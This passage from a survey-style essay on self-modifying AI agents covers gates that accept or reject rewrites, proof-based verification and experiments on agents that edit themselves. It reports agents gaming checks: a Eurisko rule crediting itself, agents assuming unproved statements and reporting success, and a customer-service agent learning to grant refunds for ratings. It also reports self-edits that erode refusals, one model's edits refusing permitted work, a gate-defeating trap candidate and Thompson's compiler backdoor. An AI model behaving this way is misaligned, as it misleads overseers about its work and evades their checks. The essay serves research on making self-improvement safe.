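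Surveys published in 2026 give similar advice. Luo, Bai and colleagues write in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that no changeable component should both propose and judge a change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives the example of a coding agent that may propose new skills but may not modify its security tests or expand its own permissions. Pu and colleagues recommend that the new version be unable to modify whatever makes the final decision on changes, controls permissions or can restore an earlier version.

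This advice rests partly on known failures. Pu and colleagues describe a system whose evaluator changed along with the skills it was judging. When researchers removed its fixed reference points, one of its measures passed nearly everything. They admit their recommendation is inferred from cases of tampering and still needs testing.

### When the fixed part falls behind

A part that is kept fixed also can't keep up with changes in the rest of the agent. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) compares coding agents that edit themselves with agents edited by the original, unchanged agent. The table gives the share of attempted edits that produced a working agent on two sets of programming tasks.

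| Who makes the edits | SWE-bench, whole run | First half | Second half | Polyglot, whole run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The current agent | 49% | 43% | 55% | 75% |
| The original agent | 33% | 42% | 23% | 23% |

The two editors did about equally well on SWE-bench at first, but the original agent got worse as the agents it was editing became less like it. The paper found no sign that better agents make more valuable edits; their advantage was breaking the program less often. These results count against keeping the part that proposes changes fixed, and the 2013 design already leaves that part free to change.

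A fixed judge can also become unreliable as the agent improves. In one case that Luo and colleagues review, a robot's saved verifier was wrong about 91% of the later attempts that it passed. A judge trained on the clumsy failures of an early robot may not detect the subtler failures of a better one. Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the judge fixed during each update, then testing it against real outcomes and revising it before the next. A proof checker for T shouldn't have this problem, because the rules of arithmetic don't change when the suggester improves, though its axioms about the world could still go out of date.

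One compromise is to keep the requirements fixed and let the mechanisms that enforce them change. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) prevents the improvement procedure from changing the safety requirements or an independent evaluator, but allows new versions of the safeguards. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. Agents can work on the system's own source code, but an agent that can also weaken the statement of a theorem or add an assumption can make a proof succeed without improving anything. Pu and colleagues note that L3M therefore requires someone other than the optimising agent to control the specifications.

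This arrangement seems sensible, but it gives up some of the appeal of a fixed core. The designers could read the van's protected chip once and never look at it again. If the safeguards keep changing, someone has to understand each new version and judge it against the requirements.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides are partly talking about different agents. The kernel in *Infinity Machine* has to withstand a language model proposing edits in a set format. The 2013 objections concern an agent that can act on the world in many ways and may be much more intelligent than its designers. A fixed core could be good engineering for current systems and still fail against an agent like that.

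A useful experiment would give an agent ordinary actions that could change its core indirectly, such as running scripts on another computer or altering the records its verifier reads. Researchers could count how often the agent used one of these routes and repeat the test with more capable models. If more capable models did so more often, the 2013 objections would look right. If all the models rarely did so, that would support the claim that the core can be kept fixed, though only against the routes included in the test. Pu and colleagues propose a related test in which, while the agent has tasks running elsewhere, people issue stop and restore commands before and after a rewrite and record which tasks stop.

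To measure how much an agent loses when part of it is kept fixed, researchers often compare a run in which the part that makes improvements may change with one in which it stays frozen. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that the two runs soon reach different states, so the comparison can't show whether a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same starting point. To test that, researchers would need to start both improvers from identical agents with equal budgets. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of those 26 compared improvers this way.

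Experiments can't cover agents far more capable than any that exist, so a full answer would also need theory. Requirements that hold for each update separately may not hold once the updates are combined and the updating procedure itself changes. Pu and colleagues list the conditions under which they do hold as an open problem. A core that nothing can alter may still accept a bad rewrite, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves limits on any procedure that accepts or rejects proposed rewrites.

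## Whether a check can pass good rewrites and stop bad ones

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite. The van's nightly test is a simple example. If a gate accepts a bad rewrite, the agent may lose its goal or the designers may lose their guarantee. A gate can also reject a good rewrite, which leaves the agent less capable than it could be. It's easy to avoid only one of these mistakes, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad rewrite. Researchers disagree about whether a gate can be safe and still pass enough good rewrites to be useful.

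### Rice's theorem and the usual reply

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

No gate can always determine whether a routine would ever drain the van's battery. For any program P, we can write a routine that runs P and then, if P finishes, drives until the battery is flat. This routine drains the battery exactly when P finishes, so such a gate could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

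The usual reply, which Yudkowsky illustrated with chip design, is that an agent can confine itself to programs it understands. The van's gate could accept only candidates that send their routes through an exact copy of the old step 2 before the van moves. It would reject many safe routines that work differently, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a gate that is too strict.

The reply is correct, but it leaves open how many good rewrites such a check would reject and how capable the agent could become using only those that pass.

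### A candidate that contains the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* formalizes the trade-off. In its model, a proposer produces candidate programs, and a gate compares each one with the present agent and must always finish with a yes or no. Each program has a true score, which may be impossible to compute. A gate is reliable if it accepts only candidates with a higher true score than the present agent, and non-conservative if it accepts every such candidate. The main theorem is that no gate can be both reliable and non-conservative.

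The proof takes any gate and builds a candidate that defeats it. The candidate carries a copy of the gate and does the following when it runs:

1. It runs the gate on the question of whether to replace the present agent with this very candidate.
2. If the gate accepts, the candidate performs badly.
3. If the gate rejects, the candidate performs well.

In the van's case, the candidate would stay in the depot if the nightly test accepted it and drive excellent routes if the test rejected it, so the test would be wrong either way. The candidate has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some behaviour scores higher than another.

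For a gate that judges single candidates, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also considers an easier job, in which the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, and can read the code of the program that writes the list. That program can put a trap like the one above first and fill the rest of the list with copies of the present agent. The gate then fails whatever it does, because the trap performs badly if picked and is a missed improvement if the gate picks a copy or nothing.

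The paper also considers some obvious ways out:

- **A gate that flips coins** and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either. A computer could work through every sequence of coin flips, calculate the chance of acceptance and round it to a yes or no, which would give a perfect gate without coins.
- **A secret gate** makes the trap harder to build, but the trap still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.
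- **A gate with a memory** is a different gate in each state of its memory, and each of those has its own trap.

The theorems don't cover a check that consults a person, because a person isn't a procedure of the required kind. They therefore leave open whether human judgement is reliable.

These worst-case results prove that every gate has a candidate that defeats it, but not that an ordinary proposer would ever produce one. A program that only searches for faster routes gains nothing by including a copy of the nightly test. The results become more relevant if the proposer is rewarded for passing the gate, because that reward may favor candidates that behave one way at the gate and another way afterwards.

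### Limits that bring a guarantee back

The impossibility depends on programs that may run for any length of time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a guarantee is possible if the designers fix three limits: how long each candidate may run, how many candidates the gate considers, and how long the proposer may take to write each one. The gate can then run every candidate to its time limit and pick one that scores higher than the present agent. It will always find an improvement if the list contains one, and will never accept a candidate that isn't an improvement.

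The trap no longer works because it would have to run the gate inside itself. With a hundred candidates and an hour for each, the gate may need a hundred hours. A candidate that tries to run the whole gate can't finish in its own hour, so it scores zero.

However, the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and the true score can fall while that score rises. Suppose the nightly test uses ten lists of addresses and allows a minute for each. The first routine solves all ten lists but needs two minutes per list, so it scores 0. A rewrite solves one list in under a minute but can no longer solve another at all. The test score rises to 1, while the true score, the number of lists the routine can solve at any speed, falls to 9. After five such rewrites, both scores are 5. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a chain like this exists for any even number of tasks, with no trap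 and no hostile proposer. Its remedy is to retest occasionally with a much longer limit, though it is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the retest schedule.

Designers can instead keep the true score and give up on accepting every improvement. A gate that accepts only candidates with a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, never accepts a bad one if its proof system is sound. But it misses infinitely many good ones. Proving an improvement sometimes requires proving that the present program would run forever without succeeding, and no sound proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

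### Endless changes on a finite risk budget

A gate doesn't have to be perfect if its mistakes become rare quickly enough. Take the worst case, in which every candidate is unsafe. A gate that wrongly accepts 0.1% of them has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand candidates without a mistake. Now let the chance of a mistake on candidate number n be 1% divided by n². The total is

1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.6%

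so the agent has a better than 98% chance of never accepting an unsafe change, however long it runs.

A gate can meet this condition by rejecting nearly everything. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore adds a second one. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts candidate n if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts candidate n if it is safe. The two conditions are

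δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite

Without the second condition, the agent would eventually stop changing.

Scrivens shows that one common kind of gate can't meet both when the risk falls like 1/n² or any similar power of n. This gate, a classifier, measures some features of a candidate and accepts it if they look safe enough. Suppose it gives each candidate a single score. Unsafe candidates score 0 on average and safe ones score 1, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap a lot, so a threshold high enough to stop nearly all unsafe candidates also stops most safe ones:

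| Unsafe candidates accepted | Threshold | Safe candidates accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 9.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.33% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.009% |

The 1%/n² schedule requires these thresholds for candidates 1, 10 and 100. If all the candidates were safe, a gate on this schedule would accept an average of about 0.25 candidates in total, however many it checked.

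The general proof uses the inequality

tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where β is less than 1 and C depends on how much the two groups overlap. If δₙ falls like 1/n² and β is 0.75, then tₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^1.5, and those chances add up to a finite total too. The proof fails for risks that fall very slowly but still have a finite total, such as 1/(n(ln n)²), and the best possible classifier might then meet both conditions.

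Even then, it would pass very few changes in any practical length of time. With the same bell curves and a total risk of 1, Scrivens calculates that a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes in a million steps. A gate with no false acceptances that passes half of the safe candidates would accept 500,000. A total risk of 1 is generous, since it allows one unsafe change on average if every candidate is unsafe. With a total risk of 0.01, the same formula puts the limit at about two safe changes in a million steps.

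Scrivens gives an example of a gate that does meet both conditions. It measures how far a candidate is from a program already known to be safe. Suppose numerical settings control the van's routine, and the present settings always bring it home with at least 10% of its charge left. Suppose also that moving the settings by one unit never changes the charge used by more than 2 percentage points. Then any candidate within 10/2 = 5 units of the present settings is safe, so the gate only has to measure that distance.

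Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with 147,456 adjustable numbers. A change counted as safe if a standard measure of the model's error in predicting text stayed below twice its starting value. All fifty changes tested inside the permitted distance were safe, and the gate passed an estimated 35% of changes. But the permitted distance was based on an estimate of how sensitive the model was, so the gate could be relied on to stop every unsafe change only if that estimate was high enough. The gate was also cautious, since 92 of the 100 changes tested outside the permitted distance were safe.

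The two gates differ because they examine different things. A classifier uses a summary in which safe and unsafe candidates overlap. The distance gate checks the settings themselves, and every candidate within its limit is safe. As Scrivens acknowledges, the theorem would also not apply to a classifier whose features separated the two groups perfectly.

The theorem assumes settings that vary continuously, and Scrivens warns that it may not apply to discrete changes, which include edits to a designed agent's source code. A gate can also accept endless changes without the agent making much progress, because every accepted candidate stays within five units of where the van started. Before the agent can go further, someone has to establish that a new starting point is safe.

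### Higher scores and worse learning

A rewrite can improve an agent's score by every available measure and still make it unable to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension. Their agent changes itself only when it can prove that the change raises its utility immediately, so a proof requirement alone doesn't prevent the problem. (Schmidhuber's target theorem counts all future reward, which would in principle include the later cost.)

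Suppose the van's program predicts from the temperature whether a certain road will be slow. It uses a polynomial, a formula such as a + bx + cx² where x is the temperature, and predicts a slow day when the result is positive. A polynomial whose highest power is d can fit any record of d + 1 different temperatures, so one with powers up to 29 can fit thirty days of data perfectly even if the slow days were pure chance. If the gate favours rewrites that fit the past month better, it may accept one extra power after another until the formula only reproduces that month and is useless for predicting tomorrow.

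The capacity of a family of formulas is the largest number of examples that it can fit whatever the right answers are. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn reliably from a limited amount of data if and only if all the formulas it could ever reach through its own changes, taken together, have a finite capacity. They propose a gate with two requirements:

- The candidate must beat the present version on separate data, by enough to cover sampling error plus a fixed margin τ.
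- It must belong to a family whose capacity the designers capped before anyone looked at that data.

With high probability, every change that passes reduces the true error by at least τ. One calculation covers the whole family of formulas, so the chance that this guarantee fails doesn't grow with the number of changes. The agent runs that risk only once, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from proof. But the gate can accept only a limited number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best formula in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the limit is twenty. That is too few for an agent that must keep changing forever, but it is close to the number Christiano thought people should plan for.

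The result also assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, and Yudkowsky did not expect this to hold for a self-improving agent. The gate must also stay in place. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may weaken the gate if it benefits from doing so, so the gate needs a safeguard, and that safeguard needs one too. They suggest keeping the gate fixed, enforcing it from outside, or requiring any change to it to preserve the cap, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

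*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), by the same team, applies the idea to safety. It argues that an agent can keep performing well while it loses the ability to take in corrections. Suppose the van's program learns from journey times and from the dispatcher's corrections, and each rewrite halves the weight it gives to corrections. After ten rewrites, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The nightly test includes no corrections, so it would not detect this change. A better gate would give each candidate a batch of corrections and measure how much its later behaviour changed. This is a position paper supported by a small artificial experiment, so it does not show how often real agents would fail such a check.

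### Proofs without a person to guide them

A check that requires proofs can pass only the rewrites for which the agent can find one. When Yudkowsky wrote about chip verification, a person still had to choose the intermediate steps of a proof, which limited how much anyone could verify. By 2026, AI systems were choosing those steps.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested a general coding agent on Iris, a library of theorems for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once in shared memory. A single proof in Iris can take an expert days. They deleted the proofs from its core and asked the agent to write new ones. A proof checker returned any errors in each attempt, and the agent could retry up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 theorems in about 380 hours of computing, 79% of them on the first attempt. Earlier AI provers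 had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems in generally easier collections. The agent also proved 72 theorems that nobody had yet proved in Lean, so it wasn't only recalling published proofs. But people had written all the theorem statements.

Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

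*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software, including encryption and secure messaging, that AI agents wrote and an automatic prover checked, confirming 49,280 separate statements about it. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, compared with roughly six weeks for a junior developer doing comparable work by hand, though Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it runs without crashes and similar errors. For just a few components, they also show that the code computes the right result. None of them shows that a whole communication protocol is correct or secure.

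Large projects were harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects in which they had to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent tested in August 2026 completed 27. The unsolved projects mostly involved properties that depend on many parts of a program, and a self-modifying agent would have many such properties.

Making proofs easier to find weakens one old objection to MIRI's approach, that proving things about a realistic system would take too much work. But the Löbian obstacle would remain even if finding proofs took no effort.

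### What the proof is about

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, but someone still has to write the right specification. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, and put two items in the wrong order when it calculated the encryption keys. The prover accepted the code because nobody had specified the order of the items. The two computers appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed when the code was used with a standard SSH program.

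The agents also looked for easier ways to pass. When one couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent marked pieces of code as exempt from proof instead.

Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempt to prove a false statement, but it would accept a valid proof of one that is true but too weak. The post also describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not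 met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much the specification matters, using 500 real bug reports from open-source software. About a quarter of the AI-written fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some other input. When the researchers gave the agent a correct formal specification, the share of bugs it fixed rose from 85% to 95%. When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually described only part of the required behaviour. A van specification that covers routes but not customers' addresses has the same fault.

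One response is to let machines write everything except the specifications and have people concentrate on those. Philipp (2026) built such a system in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, with software that stops the agents from editing a specification once people have reviewed it. He notes that this can also prevent a mistake in the specification from being corrected. The system checks the proof tools too, and it found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, which are programs that search for answers to logical problems. In one test, he swapped two commands in a checker that had been proved correct. The altered version still passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. He then extended the correctness proof to cover the step that prints the result.

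A mistake in the specification or the checker is one of Yudkowsky's shared risks, which don't grow with the number of changes. But this holds only if nothing is searching for the mistake. An agent that tries millions of candidate rewrites to find one that passes is more likely to find such a mistake than an engineer who submits ten.

### Measuring how good a gate can be

The theorems rule out a perfect check for arbitrary programs, so the remaining disagreement is about how good an imperfect one can be. Researchers could collect several thousand proposed rewrites of a working agent and use slow, expensive testing to find out which were good. They could then count how many bad rewrites each check accepted and how many good ones it rejected, and repeat the test with more capable proposers that had seen the check's past decisions. If a check went on accepting, say, a third of the good rewrites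 and none of the bad ones as the proposers improved, the case for checks would be much stronger. If it could block the bad rewrites only by rejecting nearly everything, the pessimists would be right about checks in practice as well as in the worst case.

Counting failures can't confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, so a gate based on proofs needs another kind of test. One team could specify what an agent's successors must and must not do, and a second could try to build a harmful successor that meets the specification. The second team's success rate would indicate how well the specification captured what the designers intended. Ma and colleagues did something similar for bug fixes, where the intended behaviour is fairly narrow. A specification for a whole agent has to cover far more.

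## What programs that rewrote themselves have shown

For more than forty years, researchers have been building programs that edit themselves, so we have some direct evidence about what happens to readable code when a program edits it. In one early case, people wrote the whole starting program by hand. Most recent systems put readable code around a trained language model, which makes the edits.

### Eurisko

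Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote Eurisko in the early 1980s. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for finding things worth trying. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed the failure of his earlier program, AM, on its inability to discover new heuristics. Eurisko could apply its heuristics to other heuristics, so it could rewrite the rules it ran on. Lenat wrote in his report *The Nature of Heuristics* that a new rule can be a broader version of an old one, or a narrower version, for instance when somebody notices an exception.

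Lenat found that small changes to the raw code of a rule nearly always produced something useless, so he designed a language in which each rule had separate, labelled parts for its conditions, actions and other properties. Edits to these parts succeeded more often. The language also made the rules easier for people to read.

Eurisko's concepts and rules had a score called Worth, with a maximum of 1,000. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, a journalist's account, describes how one score changed in a war game where players design fleets of spaceships. Energy guns started with a Worth of 500, but Eurisko found in simulated battles that ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them, and it eventually lowered the score to 100.

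Eurisko raised a rule's Worth score when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery, and it used high-scoring rules more often. One rule that Eurisko wrote soon reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually worked out that this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg compare such rules to viruses in the Alignment Forum's article on Eurisko.

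Lenat found this hard to prevent because the rules could edit any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

Lenat could still read the rule after the edit because it was written in a language he had designed, though he had to watch it run before he understood why it scored so well. The edit damaged the Worth score, which Eurisko used to decide what to pursue. Lenat looked into the rule because its score was suspiciously high, so a rule that was wrongly credited only occasionally might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

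Eurisko won a national tournament of the fleet game, and won again the next year although the organisers changed the rules a week beforehand. They then said they would cancel the competition if Lenat entered a third time. But during the design runs Lenat had gone through the results about every twelve hours of machine time, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the rules would have stayed sensible without him.

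### Benchmarks instead of proofs

The original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from one of the organisations behind a newer system, calls this requirement impractical. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

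1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Agents that do well go on to more tasks.
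5. The new agent joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive matters because a bad edit can lead to a good one later. In the run on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The system did worse without an archive, and also when the first agent made all the edits.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best evolved agent solved 59.5% of a larger SWE-bench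 sample, compared with 19% for the first agent.

The language model never changed. The agents edited only the program around it, and they couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments, kept a record of every change and found no sign of harmful behaviour. In a side experiment, though, one variant satisfied a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

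People can read all of this code and trace any line in the final agent back to the edit that introduced it. But the score depends only on solved tasks, so nothing in the system favours code that people can follow. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that people can't interpret.

These are 2025 results, and newer models score far higher on SWE-bench without rewriting anything. Later systems have mostly changed how the search works:

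- **The Huxley-Gödel Machine** picks parents by how well their descendants do, because an agent's own score turned out to be a poor guide to this. Luo and colleagues report that its best agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task sample, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. That is a difference of two tasks, from single runs.
- **Live-SWE-Agent** rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).
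- **Hyperagents** lets an agent edit the procedure that produces its edits.
- **The Red Queen Gödel Machine** also lets the evaluators change, but a new evaluator must first beat the old one on a fixed set of correct answers. In one comparison its agent solved 82.1% of 28 unseen tasks, against 75% with fixed evaluators, which again is a difference of two tasks. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) stresses that the work is preliminary.

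Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine allow changes to part of the machinery that produces or judges edits. The programs can clearly improve their scores on the tests they are given, but those scores don't measure what else the edits change.

### Harmful changes that anyone could read

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects of this kind by measuring how safely agents behaved before and after learning from their own activity.

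One coding agent wrote plain-language notes on strategies from past tasks and consulted them later, while its model stayed the same. After the agent had done three rounds of ordinary programming work, researchers asked it to write harmful code. It refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4% before it had any notes, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Another system rearranged the steps a model follows to solve programming problems. It ended up with a harmless-looking workflow in which the model writes three solutions independently and combines them into one answer. With this workflow, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was for malicious software. A person could have understood every line of the workflow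 and still approved it, because the danger came from how the model behaved when following it.

Agents have behaved unsafely when reusing tools they wrote for themselves. Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second raised a security problem. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely, some because the tool was flawed from the start and others because the agent used a sound tool without a check that the new situation required.

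The changes could also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved consistently until about the sixtieth. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Its logs recorded exactly when this happened, so the cause was easy to find afterwards.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the problem arose through ordinary improvement on ordinary tasks, without an attacker corrupting the agent's notes or workflow.

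Pu and colleagues describe how practice tasks led Hyperagents to write insecure code. The programming tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. The part of the system that makes improvements added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. This is roughly what the 2013 objection to extra goals predicted, since nothing pushes the system to remove an addition that doesn't lower its score.

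### A robot that inherited a mistake

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write control programs for robots and keep useful routines and notes in a library. In one set of simulated runs, the agent had no outside judge, so it had to write its own test of whether it had succeeded. One test that it saved kept passing failed attempts.

In one run, the test for success was based on sixteen attempts. Three of these had failed, and in all three the object happened not to move. The test could tell whether the object had moved, but none of the sixteen attempts had moved the object and still failed. The test later reported success on 699 attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent stopped trying whenever the test reported success, which ended 637 attempts without another try at the grasp. It also saved the test's verdict as a fact in its notes, and the verdict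 carried over to every later session. The run succeeded on 4.6% of its tasks, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without this test.

This is one run in simulation, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. But Wang and colleagues found a milder version on real robots, where many failures came from limits the agents had set for themselves, often after a single mishap in practice. One agent decided that its arm could reach no further than 0.49 metres, and nothing in the system tested that limit again. The arm could have reached 0.56 metres if the agent had tilted the gripper fifteen degrees.

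Both mistakes were written down where people could read them, but someone had to look. An engineer who opened the library might have asked why a test rested on three failures that all looked alike. While one model was controlling a real robot live, its tool code grew from 202 lines to 3,576 over five tasks. Reading that much code carefully, at 300 lines an hour, would take about twelve hours.

In these experiments, readable code could fail much more badly than trained numbers, but a reader could have found the cause beforehand. When Wang and colleagues introduced hidden hardware faults that left the main camera in place, the written programs still succeeded about 90% of the time. When they moved the camera, the programs' success fell to 9%, while a trained controller still succeeded 69% of the time. The programs were written on the assumption that the camera was where it had always been,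 and a reader could have seen that in the code.

### An edit that was safe when it passed

A rewrite can also be correct when the gate accepts it and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They started with small programs that were known to be correct and that checked permissions before acting. Language models then edited the programs over many generations so that they would use fewer resources.

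A program can edit itself to make fewer permission checks by caching the result. The unedited program queries the permission service before every action. The edited one queries it once, then again only when the user's access token gets a new version number. This passes every test as long as any change in permission also changes the number. Suppose the service then lets users delegate permission to each other. If somebody withdraws the original permission, the delegate's token keeps its old number, and the edited program continues to act without authority. The unedited program still works correctly because it doesn't rely on the number.

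The researchers introduced new conditions like this one after four generations. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed every earlier test. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did every original program.

They then ran 48 longer histories with two existing self-improvement systems, one of which used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and keeping its archive. Both systems rank programs by stored scores, and the unsafe programs' scores dated from before the change. The table compares keeping the old scores with recalculating them using the new tests. The last column gives results on tests that combined events in ways the editors had never seen.

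| Scores used to choose the running program | Unsafe | Fully correct | Unsafe in unfamiliar combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Recalculated scores | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

In all 22 unsafe histories, the archive already contained a correct program, but the system didn't use it. Rechecking only the program that the model would edit next didn't help, because the running program could still be unsafe.

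Failures also persisted when the system tested everything properly. If the running program and both proposed replacements failed the tests, a common practice was to reject the replacements and keep the current program running, even though the tests had shown it to be unsafe. Going back to the original program fixed this every time in the experiment. If the rules have changed so much that even the original fails, the system has to stop until it has a program that passes.

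The original was also useful for repairs. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations when models tried to repair the failed version, but only one was when they edited the original instead. The gap was much smaller for stronger models, which could usually repair either version.

Systems could stay safe and still improve. Those that tested every candidate fully, or went back to an earlier version that still passed, ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests. The tasks were small, and *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* assumes that the tests are right and that the first program is correct. The second assumption suits a designed agent fairly well, since people can check the first program before it runs. They can also easily keep a copy, so that they have a version they understand to fall back on.

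### What people can read and what they can't

In most of these systems, people can read the code, every change to it, the prompts, the saved notes and the test logs, so researchers can trace the bad refund to one conversation and the robot's failures to one test. Nobody can read the language model in the same way. People can read the model's proposal to remember permissions and the reason it gave, but they can't confirm that reason by inspecting the billions of numbers that produced the proposal. The model is also part of the finished agent, so reading the program around it shows when the agent will call the model and what it will do with the answer, but not what the answer will be.

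The model can change too. Shao and colleagues tested systems that train a model on tasks the model itself generates. Safety fell in every model they tested this way, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Reviewing the code or the training data then wouldn't reveal the problem. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

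Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made a related point about ordinary software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns readable source code into instructions for a machine. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version builds the next. Thompson described how someone could abuse this:

1. Change the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
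2. Change the source again so that, when it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Compile this source and install the result.
4. Delete both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, and anyone can read it. But the installed compiler puts both changes into every new version of itself that it builds, so reading the source will never reveal the secret password. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't create themselves, however carefully they check its source.

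In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a practical reply that checks the installed compiler by rebuilding it independently. A tester first compiles the compiler's clean source with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like the installed one, although its machine instructions will differ. The tester then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the installed compiler came from that source, the result should match it bit for bit. Nobody has to read machine instructions, but the method requires repeatable builds and a second compiler that doesn't contain the same trick.

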